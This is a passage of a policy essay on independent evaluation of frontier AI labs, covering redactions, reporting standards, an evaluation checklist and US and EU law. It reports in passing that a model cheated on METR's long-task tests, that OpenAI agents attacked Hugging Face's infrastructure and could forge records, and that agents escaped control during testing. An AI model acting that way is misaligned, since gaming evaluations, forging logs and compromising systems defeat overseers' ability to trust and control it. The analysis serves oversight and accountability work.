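Security is the best reason for redaction, but it often applies only temporarily. Instructions for getting around a monitor are much less dangerous once the company has repaired it, though instructions for making a biological weapon stay dangerous. The public rarely needs either to judge a company's safety work, so evaluators give up little by leaving them out.

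Trade secrets are harder to assess, because the same training details may both help a rival and explain why a model misbehaves. Both companies may go public at valuations of a trillion dollars or more, as Reuters notes, which makes their secrets more valuable but also gives them more reason to hide bad news. Evaluators should ask how a competitor could use the information that the company wants to remove. The question is easy to answer for a new training method, but much harder for the share of sabotage attempts that a monitor missed.

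*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) describes a "mutual privacy problem", in which evaluators and AI companies each need information that the other wants to keep private. For example, if an evaluator published every test question, companies might train their next models on the answers. Some omissions therefore protect the evaluation, and the evaluator's report should distinguish these from redactions that the company requested.

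Lawmakers deciding whether to regulate the internal use of AI need to know how often safeguards fail and how serious the failures are, but they usually don't need the code. A sensible default would be to publish conclusions, counts, dates and the severity of each problem, and to keep designs and working attacks private. Other experts could not check the private evidence, so a second evaluation organisation or a government agency could receive the full report in confidence. This would slightly increase the risk of a leak, but readers would no longer depend on a single team's word.

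Evaluators can also check a company's redactions. For its 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage, METR read the report with and without redactions. It found that Anthropic had marked them accurately and that its public reasons justified them on balance. In its updated review of the section on automated research, METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave out non-public evidence. An evaluator can agree with a report's conclusion without endorsing what the report leaves out, so readers should check whether the review says it assessed the omissions.

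Concern about future access can also lead evaluators to hold back, even when no secrets are at stake. METR and Redwood told readers of the Hugging Face report that they had worried about deterring other companies from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents. This affected their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction. The worry is reasonable as long as companies can refuse to let anyone in, but it can justify leaving out almost anything a company dislikes. Evaluators who leave something out for this reason should say so rather than let readers assume it was for security.

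## What an evaluation report should state, and the standards that are missing

There is no agreed rule on what an embedded evaluator must report, to whom, how soon or in what form. Anthropic and OpenAI have both acknowledged the lack of standards. When Anthropic named Faculty as its first embedded evaluator, it was still working out how Faculty would report its findings, according to Reuters. In a passage quoted by thezvi, OpenAI said it was sharing its protocols partly to advance discussion of norms that "have yet to be standardized".

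Each engagement therefore has its own reporting arrangement, from Apollo Research's two public reports to Goodfire's findings, which are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. The White House Accord includes independent evaluation as one of its four safety measures, but the one-page text does not specify how to carry out the reviews, according to Reuters.

### What readers cannot tell without common rules

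Suppose two companies each publish an outside evaluation that found "no evidence of sabotage". One team read 6,000 randomly chosen records of internal use, and the other read 50. By the 3/*n* rule, the first team can rule out a rate above about 1 in 2,000, while the second can rule out only a rate above about 1 in 17. The first result is 120 times as strong, but readers can't know this unless each report states how many records the team read.

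Readers also can't see what a report leaves out unless the evaluators mention it. METR's summary of its Claude Opus 5.5 evaluation handles this well. It covers whether the model could speed up AI research and states that it does not assess alignment, Tom's Guide reports. It also discloses that Anthropic could review and edit the summary and that METR approved the final text. Without the statement about alignment, readers could easily have mistaken a finding about research ability for a verdict on the model's overall safety. METR chose to include these details, and another evaluator could omit them without breaking any rule.

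When no report appears, the public has to guess why. Suppose one evaluation in five finds a serious problem. If 90% of clean results are published within three months but only 40% of serious ones are, because companies dispute more of the text, then after three months of silence there is a 60% chance that the evaluators found something serious. Outsiders don't know the real rates, and may not even know that an evaluation has begun. METR's inquiry into Anthropic's own incidents has produced no known report. It may need more time, but without a published deadline, outsiders can't tell whether it is late.

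Companies and evaluators could avoid this uncertainty by publishing the scope, start date and due date of each evaluation before it begins. Medical researchers register clinical trials in advance for much the same reason. Apollo and OpenAI have done part of this by announcing the four claims and the two planned reports.

The lack of standards also lets a company choose the least demanding evaluator. If one evaluator insists on disclosing every redaction and another doesn't, the company can hire the second and still describe the result as an independent evaluation. A common minimum would make this harder. Charnock and colleagues expect that following shared standards would also reduce the time companies spend negotiating terms.

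### Three time horizons for one model

METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a single choice in a report can matter. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task the model can complete about half the time. It measures length by how long a skilled person would need.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks in METR's test. When METR counted those attempts as failures, it estimated a time horizon of 11.3 hours, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). When METR counted them as successes, the estimate rose to more than 270 hours, beyond the range in which METR considers its test reliable. A third way of handling them gave about 71 hours.

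For example, suppose a model tries tasks of a certain length 100 times, succeeding honestly 40 times, failing 30 times and cheating 30 times. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 57% (40 out of 70) if the evaluators exclude the attempts in which it cheated. Tasks of this length are therefore beyond the model's time horizon under the first method but within it under the other two.

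The table shows what a reader might believe after seeing only one of METR's estimates, assuming an eight-hour working day.

| Time horizon | Working time | What a reader might believe |
|---|---|---|
| 11.3 hours | About a day and a half | The model can do short assignments, but people still have to direct it every day or two |
| About 71 hours | Nine days | The model can take over a task that would occupy a specialist for almost two weeks |
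| Over 270 hours | Nearly seven weeks | The model can carry out a substantial project alone |

The highest estimate is 24 times the lowest, which equals about 18 months of progress if time horizons double every four months.

The most useful estimate depends on the question. An employer deciding what work to delegate should prefer the lowest, because a task completed by cheating is usually worthless. But the lowest estimate may understate what the model can do, since the model might have completed some of those tasks honestly if it hadn't found a shortcut. The highest may overstate it, because a model can exploit a flaw in a scoring program without being able to do the work.

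None of the three estimates measures how often the model cheated, which may matter more for safety than the time horizon. A good report would give the number of cheating attempts, describe a few, and show the estimate under each way of counting them.

### Proposed rules for the terms of an evaluation

Several groups have proposed standards, all voluntary. The best known is the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, published on 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay. The forum is an industry group chaired by Conrad Stosz, who is also head of governance at Transluce, according to NPR.

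The letter calls on all frontier AI companies to embed evaluators who examine serious incidents and company practices as well as models. Evaluators should have full editorial control and should disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. AI companies should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on what they find. Reuters reports that the letter also calls for broad access and protection from retaliation.

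Two of the conditions directly concern what a report should contain. Evaluators should disclose how they worked, what they found, what kind of access they had and what else they agreed with the company. Companies should also embed several organisations and encourage them to share how their conclusions differ from one another's and from those of the company's employees. This second condition is especially useful for embedded work, because evaluators inside a company can learn that its experts disagree, and a report that gives only the evaluators' final verdict would omit that disagreement.

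These are principles, so one evaluator could satisfy them by describing its methods in a paragraph and another in 40 pages. The conditions have also proved hard to enforce. Anthropic must approve what SecureBio publishes, and Transluce accepted a ban on publishing results about OpenAI's internal-only models. If the organisation whose head of governance chairs the forum can't obtain full editorial control, smaller evaluators probably can't either.

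The forum also has a longer standard from 2025, AEF-1, or *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. It requires "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated", as quoted by Charnock and colleagues. They point out that it doesn't specify when an evaluator needs a particular kind of access. A company could therefore claim that access through an ordinary interface was "sufficient" for a test that the evaluator thought required fine-tuning.

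AEF-1 also covers conflicts of interest, but Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that its rules have serious gaps:

- Its check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers.
- It requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor of the company under evaluation, but does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them.
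- It is lenient about ties to family, friends and colleagues.
- Donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.
- It cannot stop a company from using future access to influence a current evaluation.

To illustrate these problems, Bak-Coleman imagines a man who gives his sister his shares in an AI company and leaves to start an evaluation organisation. Their father, who invested in the company, funds the new organisation through his charity. During the evaluation, the sister offers her brother a job at four times his salary, plus equity to replace what he gave away.

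The forum could close most of these gaps with a few sentences, for example by covering jobs in the previous two years and any offer received during the work. Future access is harder to address because the company controls it, but the evaluator can at least report whether it has asked the company for further work or expects any. Stricter rules would exclude more people from a field that already has too few experts, so disclosing a tie would sometimes be better than banning it.

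OpenAI's September principles are similar in many respects. Under them, Reuters reports, the company and its assessors should agree on scope and access before testing and disclose methods and conflicts, and the assessors should control their findings. But the principles also let labs protect sensitive information, an exception that a company can interpret broadly. OpenAI would judge its own compliance, which is a good reason not to rely on a standard written by one company. Mother Jones was suspicious of the word "shared" in OpenAI's phrase "stronger shared standards", arguing that a truly independent investigation would not give the company the final say over so much of what evaluators examine.

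METR's October proposals call for prompt publication and for openness about redactions and limits on access, which would give evaluators more protection. The call for prompt publication needs a specific deadline, though. An agreement could require publication within 60 days of the end of the work, and a short public notice if the evaluators miss that date. METR says its July proposal for investigating incidents also discusses how to share the findings.

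### Proposed rules for the contents of a report

OpenAI has also published more detailed advice about tests, in OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). According to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, evaluators increasingly need to disclose:

- the system they tested
- its access to tools and the evaluation harness (the software that runs the model through a test)
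- the methods they used to bring out its abilities
- the resources available
- the checks they performed to validate the results

The Hugging Face attack shows why the harness belongs on this list. Tom's Guide reports that OpenAI found its agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by more than a factor of 100 when they ran in the ordinary ChatGPT setup. A fall of that size would, for example, reduce a rate of 2% of tasks to below 0.02%. A report that gave either rate and named the model but not the setup could therefore be badly misleading.

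These disclosures would make tests much easier to compare and repeat, but they are less useful for an embedded evaluator's other work, such as interviewing staff or checking whether the company kept a promise. That work needs its own disclosures, such as who chose the interviewees and which records the company refused to provide.

STREAM, a reporting standard from 2025, covers tests in more detail but initially focused on the narrower risk that AI could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Its researchers consulted experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Under STREAM, a report should include details such as what a test measures, how the testers scored the answers and how people performed on the same questions. The comparison with people is particularly helpful because a score of 60% is hard to interpret without knowing whether experts get 40% or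 95%. But STREAM is for model reports that developers publish themselves, so it was not designed to cover an evaluator's independence or a company's redactions.

Apollo Research's principles come closer to what an embedded report needs. They centre on public verdicts about a company's safety claims, and Apollo calls them a "minimal starting point". Apollo also warns that evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions. A report, or a later update to it, should therefore state what the company decided to do about each serious finding. For its OpenAI pilot, Apollo has promised to set out its methods, conclusions and limitations, including questions it could not assess. That would help readers distinguish reassuring findings from questions left unanswered. However, Apollo wrote its principles for the risk that models covertly subvert their developers,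 so an evaluator of biological risks would have to adapt them.

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document*, which offers guidance to third-party evaluators. The network's members are the European Union and nine countries, including the United States and the United Kingdom. The UK's AI Security Institute expects the guidance to make evaluations easier to compare. The network's support matters because its members don't compete with the labs or sell evaluations to them, but its guidance cannot make a company hand over evidence.

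The industry's own advice gives companies more discretion. Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, described how its member firms carry out third-party assessments "where appropriate". That wording lets each firm decide when it needs an assessment. The Forum reasonably sees outside assessment as a way to confirm a company's results, add independent methods and supply missing expertise.

### A scale for the depth of an audit

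Proponents of frontier AI auditing have suggested giving each audit one of four AI Assurance Levels. AAL-1 is a time-limited audit of a system, and AAL-4 is continuous verification that would be reliable even if someone tried to deceive the auditors. The levels quickly show readers roughly how much confidence an audit can justify, which is useful because many of the underlying details are confidential and hard for non-experts to interpret.

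None of the known embedded evaluations seems close to the highest level. Transluce has only six weeks at OpenAI. METR's work at Anthropic has no announced end date, but METR depends largely on records that Anthropic keeps. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack showed that AI agents can forge such records, so auditors would need protection against deception by the models as well as the company.

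A level would measure how thoroughly the auditors looked, but not what they found. A company whose model received a damning audit at a high level could still advertise the level, so any published level should appear next to the verdict. A single level could also hide differences within one evaluation, such as excellent access to a model and almost no access to staff.

### A checklist for evaluation reports

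No single proposal covers everything readers need, but together the proposals provide most of a good checklist. The table lists 11 items, each based on a proposal or example. The last column applies the checklist to METR's summary page for its May 2026 review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report.

| What a report should state | Basis for the item | Is it on METR's summary page? |
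|---|---|---|
| The question or claim | Apollo Research | Yes |
| The exact system, its setup and the date | OpenAI | In part: it names the models but gives no details of METR's own tests |
| What evaluators could see, and what the company refused to show them | AI Evaluator Forum | In part: it mentions non-public material and refers to an appendix |
| Methods, including how evaluators brought out abilities and scored results | OpenAI | In part: it gives the grounds for METR's main objections |
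| Results as counts, under each reasonable way of scoring | The time-horizon example | In part: it mentions one miscounted answer but not the total of 16 |
| Checks on the results | OpenAI | No |
| Questions the evaluators could not answer | Apollo's terms at OpenAI | No |
| Disagreements with the company or other evaluators | AI Evaluator Forum | Yes |
| The company's edits, redactions and approval rights | METR's October proposals | In part: it explains why there are two versions |
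| Payment and other ties | AI Evaluator Forum | No |
| Who has a fuller version, and when updates will follow | The monitoring test at OpenAI | In part: it links to the full review and promises an update if needed |

An evaluation report should state which dates its findings cover, because a company may change its system while evaluators are still studying it. In their test of OpenAI's monitoring system, METR and Redwood Research specified that they had assessed the system as it existed on and before 21 July, and noted that OpenAI was expanding it during the exercise, according to The Straits Times. Readers of the October summary therefore knew that the results might not apply to the current system.

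The checklist need not make reports much longer. Evaluators could answer most items in one sentence each on the first page and put the details in an appendix. They should also say when an item does not apply, so that readers don't wonder whether it was left out by mistake.

### METR's May review measured against the checklist

METR's summary page is strongest where it separates METR's agreement with Anthropic's conclusion from its criticism of the evidence. Reporting only the agreement would have been accurate but would have left out the most important criticism.

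The page also presents the revisions well by linking to both versions of the review, so readers can see how Anthropic's response changed it.

The page's main weakness is that it omits numbers. METR criticises the size of Anthropic's survey without stating on the page that only 16 employees took part. METR also bases its agreement with Anthropic partly on its own evaluations of the model, but the page gives no results from them, so readers would have to look elsewhere to check that agreement.

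Some of the missing information is available elsewhere. The updated review discloses that METR did not assess Anthropic's reasons for withholding evidence, and METR states its policy on payment on a separate page. That page also labels past evaluations as a "partnership" or as having "no company involvement", a simple way to show whether a developer took part.

Many journalists and lawmakers will read only the summary, so the most important facts belong there. METR could have added three short sentences saying that the survey had 16 respondents, that METR took no payment, and that it did not assess the reasons for Anthropic's omissions. None of these would have revealed a secret or changed METR's conclusion.

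### Should standards wait until the methods settle?

There are good reasons not to fix standards too early. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is preparing an early draft of a standard on AI testing, but does not plan to recommend specific methods in detail because, it says, AI is developing rapidly and testing methods are still changing. NIST intends to provide a general framework that people can adapt to particular systems, then hand the draft to the usual standards bodies.

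Many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots, according to OpenAI's playbook. A detailed standard written then might have required hundreds of questions and answers, and companies might still be running those tests even though their agents now work for hours with software tools. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that researchers do not yet know how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. She said that moving from single models to whole systems and groups of agents adds more sources of variation to the results.

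A bad standard could also be worse than none, because a company that can meet it with a weak test gets a certificate, and outsiders may then stop asking questions. Bak-Coleman criticizes AEF-1 partly on these grounds, since he thinks it makes evaluations look independent when they are not.

The case for waiting to set standards is much stronger for methods than for reporting. A rule that evaluators must count cheating as failure might turn out to be a mistake, but requiring them to disclose how they counted it would remain useful even if views on the best method changed. Disclosure is more important while methods are unsettled, because evaluators can't yet just name an agreed test and readers need to know what they did.

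Reporting rules would also have been useful from the start. In 2023, readers needed to know that METR's predecessor had not tested the released version of GPT-4. The tests have changed a great deal since then, but readers would still need to know whether an evaluator had tested the released version of a model.

The worry about false reassurance is harder to answer, because an evaluator could complete every item on the checklist and still run a poor test. A complete report should therefore never count as a pass, and companies should not be able to cite one as evidence that a model is safe. A reporting standard can only help other experts recognise a poor test.

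Evaluators and labs could agree now on a reporting standard that covers the items least likely to change: dates, counts, access, refusals, redactions, payment and unanswered questions. They could leave open which tests to run, how much white-box access to require and what result should stop a release. If each version of the standard expired after a year, its backers would have to decide whether it still suited the models in use. Evaluators would need to name the version they followed in each report, so that later readers would know which disclosures to expect.

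## What the law requires of labs and evaluators

No law in the United States or the European Union requires an AI company to give outside evaluators employee-level access. Some laws and bills do require audits, in which an outsider checks a company's safety practices, usually against a plan the company wrote itself.

The table compares the main laws, bills and voluntary agreements. The FRONTIER Act entries follow the text of the bill, and the White House Accord entries follow the clauses that news reports quote. Readers should check the other entries against the current statute, bill or code before relying on them, especially those marked "unconfirmed".

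| Instrument | Outside evaluation required? | Access guaranteed? | Independence rules? | Public report? | Penalty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord (voluntary) | Promised | No | Calls for an "independent" evaluator without defining the word | No | No |
| California SB 53 (law) | No, but large developers must describe their use of outside assessors | No | No | Only the developer's own | Up to $1 million per violation |
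| California SB 813 (bill, as introduced) | No, certification would be optional | Unconfirmed | The state would approve the certifying bodies | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| California AB 1405 (bill, as introduced) | No, it would register auditors | No | Unconfirmed | No | Unconfirmed |
| Illinois SB 315 (law) | Yes, annually for large developers from 2028 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
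| New York RAISE Act (law, from January 2027) | No | No | No | Only the developer's own | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| FRONTIER Act: compliance audit (federal bill) | Yes, annually | Yes | Yes | Yes, with redactions | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
| FRONTIER Act: ongoing assessment (federal bill) | Yes, with reports at least every six months | Yes | Yes, with details left to regulations | Yes, with redactions | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
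| EU AI Act (law) | Only if the European Commission appoints outside experts | Yes, for the Commission and its experts | Yes, for those experts | No | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Yes for signatories, with exceptions | Yes, "appropriate" access | Yes, in general terms | A summary, where necessary | None of its own |

### The White House Accord

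On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord* describes it as a one-page agreement that relies on voluntary commitments. Each company promises four layers of oversight:

- controls that monitor its models during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
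- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them again
- a committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The outside evaluator assesses whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). A company could arguably comply by hiring a firm for a week, showing it one monitoring system and keeping the report private. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord does not name a common auditor or a testing method. The companies will meet regularly to agree on standards, so they will write the rules for their own evaluations.

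The fourth layer is the most useful to an evaluator because it gives the board committee reports from outsiders as well as staff. That would make it harder for a manager to suppress a finding they disliked. The Accord also says it may later "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

### State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. They must also describe how they use outside assessors, but those that use none can say so. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach.

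Illinois goes further by requiring annual audits, but these don't begin until 2028, long after the first embedded evaluations at OpenAI end. An annual audit can also miss a model that the company trains, uses internally and replaces between audits. For evaluators, the most important details of the Illinois law are who chooses the auditor and which records the auditor can demand.

Two California bills from 2025 dealt with evaluators instead. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. Certification was optional, but it would have helped a developer defend itself in lawsuits over harm the model caused. AB 1405 would have created a public register of AI auditors and a way to report misconduct by them. A register would make it easier to exclude bad auditors, but it would not make labs give auditors access.

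### The FRONTIER Act

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the federal bill that comes closest to requiring embedded evaluation. It has two separate requirements for outside scrutiny. One of these, an annual compliance audit, would apply to developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. The auditor would check whether the developer had followed its own published safety plan, a question that none of OpenAI's four pilots covers.

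Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending would also have to hire a federally licensed independent verification organisation (IVO). The IVO would continuously assess whether the company's safety plan and practices were good enough, including for models used only internally, and would report at least every six months.

Both kinds of evaluator would have a right to timely access to the records, systems and staff they reasonably need. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office describes the IVO's access as "at any time", but the bill grants it "upon request". An evaluator would therefore have to know what to ask for, whereas METR's staff at Anthropic can look around for themselves. The company could also require compliance auditors to work on its premises and could restrict their notes and copies.

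The US House of Representatives bill sets strict deadlines for the IVO's findings:

| Time after the company receives the report | What must happen |
|---|---|
| Day 0 | The government receives the same report |
| Day 14 | The company tells the IVO how it will respond to the recommendations |
| Up to 7 days later | The IVO gives its opinion on whether the response is adequate |
| Day 30 | The company sends the government its response and publishes the report with redactions |

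Sending the report to the company and the government at the same time would be a large improvement on the current agreements, because the company could not negotiate over the wording before the government saw it. The company could redact trade secrets and security details from the public version, but would have to describe and justify what it removed. Federal officials and participating state attorneys general could ask the Commerce Department to review a redaction that seemed too broad.

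The independence rules are weaker. Neither the lab nor its compliance auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. Anthropic could not hire Goodfire for this audit while owning shares in it. It is less clear whether the rule would exclude Accenture, which sells services built on Claude but might not own any part of Anthropic. The bill leaves most of the conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs to later regulations.

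Developers would also choose their own evaluators, as Gujarat's factories did before the trial. But the government could order another assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings, much as engineers rechecked the pollution readings in Gujarat. It could also revoke the IVO's licence if a model the IVO had approved turned out to be unsafe. IVOs would have broad immunity from lawsuits, so the threat of losing their licence would be the main check on careless work.

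The bill's test of safety may be harder to apply than its rules on access. A developer passes if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If a company expects its model to help cure several diseases, the IVO would have to decide how large a chance of disaster those cures could justify, and expertise in testing AI gives it no special authority to decide this.

The bill also leaves a gap in enforcement. It would fine a company for refusing access or failing to respond to a report, but not for rejecting the IVO's recommendations, though regulations could require companies to follow them. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the secretary could suspend the model. The government would have much less power to act on less urgent dangers. Fathom (2026), which promoted the idea of licensed verifiers,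 supports the bill but wants the government to be able to act before a catastrophe is imminent.

#### Where the bill stands

The FRONTIER Act is not law. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July, and the House referred it to two committees the same day (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In September, Obernolte hoped for a November hearing (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Trahan has since been rewriting the bill and may continue without him. The new version would add audits of recursive self-improvement (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

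Unless both chambers pass the bill by early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Frank Pallone is likely to chair the House committee mainly responsible for it, according to *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections* (Keith, 2026). *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry, so he could still veto the bill. With 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, Democrats would need about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators to override a veto.

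### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes this risk in models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. Developers must evaluate these models and try to make them fail, but they can do this themselves.

The European Commission can also evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access, including to source code, and fine a company that refuses. For a company with yearly turnover of €30 billion, the maximum fine would be €900 million. The Commission can restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. Its experts would therefore have much stronger legal backing than METR has at Anthropic, though the Act does not guarantee a public report.

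The code of practice describes one way to comply with the Act, though companies that don't follow it can comply by other means. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, in addition to running their own tests. They can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched for a qualified evaluator and could not find one. The second exception could matter a great deal because there are so few evaluators. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

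### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners who work inside large US banks. Those examiners have access by law, so a bank cannot shut them out after a harsh review. Its regulator can also order it to change its practices, fine it or remove its managers. Banks pay for much of their own supervision, but the fees are compulsory, so a bank can't withhold them from an examiner it dislikes.

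Much of what bank examiners find stays confidential. Their reports and ratings legally belong to the regulator, and the bank generally can't publish them. One reason is that news of a weakness could cause customers to withdraw their money all at once, turning a fixable problem into a collapse.

Silicon Valley Bank's failure in March 2023 shows a weakness of this system. Examiners had 31 unresolved findings against the bank at the time, about three times as many as at similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. The examiners had found many of the problems, but their superiors were slow to use their powers, and depositors could not press for action because they could not see the findings.

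METR is in nearly the opposite position. It can publish most of what it learns at Anthropic, but it depends on the company's consent and cannot order changes. If METR found that Anthropic was using an unsafe model internally, it could warn the public but not make the company stop. The warning's effect would depend on whether customers, investors or lawmakers responded.

Bank examinations are secret because a report of weakness can make a bank fail. That reason applies less strongly to AI, because a report that a model deceives its monitors would not make the model more dangerous unless it explained how to exploit the flaw. A law for AI could therefore combine a bank examiner's right of access with an evaluator's right to publish. The FRONTIER Act tries to do this, but it gives the access to private firms that the labs hire and lets only the government suspend a model.

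### What happens if a lab breaks a voluntary promise

A public promise to admit evaluators usually isn't a contract with the public. If OpenAI ended its pilots early, the assessors might have a claim under their agreements, but an ordinary user probably would not. The most likely penalty is a loss of trust, which would be small if customers pay little attention to evaluations.

Consumer-protection law is the main alternative. Federal law and the laws of most states forbid businesses to deceive customers, and the Federal Trade Commission has long treated broken privacy promises as deception. A safety promise could also count as deception if it misled people about something that mattered to them. Amodei's and Altman's September pledges would be hard to challenge on this basis because they concern future plans and do not define "employee-like access". A false claim that independent evaluators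 had examined a model before release would be much easier to challenge because the dates alone could disprove it.

A company can make its promise more enforceable by including it in the safety plan SB 53 requires. California can then act if the company does not follow the plan or makes misleading statements about following it. The company could still remove the promise later, but would have to publish its reasons.

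A regulator can also bind a lab through an agreement. When California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, approved OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, he signed an agreement that required security commitments, according to a summary of Politico's reporting in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). A similar agreement could include access for evaluators.

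#### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, claiming that it broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and that its testing created a public nuisance. The suit may show how far courts will hold an AI company to its statements about safety, though it does not concern the promise to embed evaluators.

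California wants court orders that would change how OpenAI operates, and for the company to give up profits from the alleged misconduct, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major lab has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published since the attack.

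IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) shows that the case is still at the stage of allegations. The table separates the parts of the case that have independent support or that OpenAI has confirmed from those the state has yet to prove.

| Statement | Status |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July | OpenAI disclosed it, and METR investigated it |
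| About 700 agents took part | METR reached a similar estimate |
| OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing | The complaint says OpenAI reported this to the state; these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks |
| OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards | Allegation |
| OpenAI misled the public about safety | Allegation |
| OpenAI broke California law | No court has ruled |

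The state seeks up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would pay up to $200,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. If the court instead counted each person who saw a misleading statement, as California courts have sometimes done, the penalty for one million people could reach $2.5 billion. Florida's separate suit against OpenAI, from June, seeks up to $10,000 per violation under that state's consumer law and other claims, PPC Land (2026) reports. That suit mainly concerns ChatGPT's alleged dangers to users.

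A court order could matter more than any money OpenAI had to pay. In privacy and data security settlements, the Federal Trade Commission has often required companies to accept many years of outside assessments. If California won or settled, it could ask for similar assessments at OpenAI. A court order requiring them would give the evaluators a right of access that OpenAI could not withdraw.

The suit could also make labs more cautious, because an evaluator's report that supports a company's claim to be open about its failures can also help a prosecutor prove them. Lawyers at other labs may now advise against inviting evaluators in after an incident, or may try to bring more records under legal privilege. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by treating voluntary cooperation as a reason for a lower penalty, without making the evaluators' findings inadmissible in court.

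### Should outside evaluation be mandatory?

The strongest reason to require evaluation is that voluntary schemes cover only the companies that choose to take part. Meta and xAI have announced no embedded evaluators, and a lab with something to hide has the most reason to stay out. A law would also protect evaluators at participating labs, because they could publish a harsh report without losing their access. Senator Elizabeth Warren made a broader argument after questioning Nvidia's chief executive in a dispute over chip sales, saying his conduct showed why companies can't police themselves, the Associated Press reports. That dispute is little evidence of how labs treat evaluators.

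Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants audits for all frontier developers, told the Associated Press that more powerful models are harder to oversee. This makes evaluation more urgent, but also makes it harder to write a legal test that a model should pass. The FRONTIER Act would address this by licensing competing verifiers and letting them improve their methods. Fathom thinks this would adapt better than fixed rules, but developers could still choose the most lenient verifier.

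An outside assessment required by law can still be a poor one. Under a 2012 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, Facebook had to obtain regular privacy assessments from an outside firm. The firm, PwC, found that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively in a period when the company learned that Cambridge Analytica had misused its users' data. A weak audit of an AI lab could be just as falsely reassuring, and a government licence would give it more authority.

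Voluntary arrangements can also go further than the law. METR, for example, has more freedom to look around at Anthropic than the FRONTIER Act would guarantee. If the legal minimum became the norm, labs might stop offering more. Some employees might also speak less freely to someone who could report them to the government. These are good reasons to leave room for voluntary work, but weaker reasons to have no legal minimum.

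Trump's main objection to regulation is that it could slow American companies down in a global competition. The size of any delay depends heavily on the evaluation's design. A rule that stopped every release until an IVO approved it could cause long delays, whereas the FRONTIER Act's regular assessments would run alongside the company's work. Some large developers already accept outside evaluation. OpenAI has endorsed mandatory third-party reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

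The more immediate dispute is over who should make the rules. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Keith (2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, wants one national standard and warns that conflicting state laws hurt small businesses most. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, argues that states should be free to respond to new risks. The cost to small businesses is a weak objection to audit laws because these laws usually apply only to very large developers.

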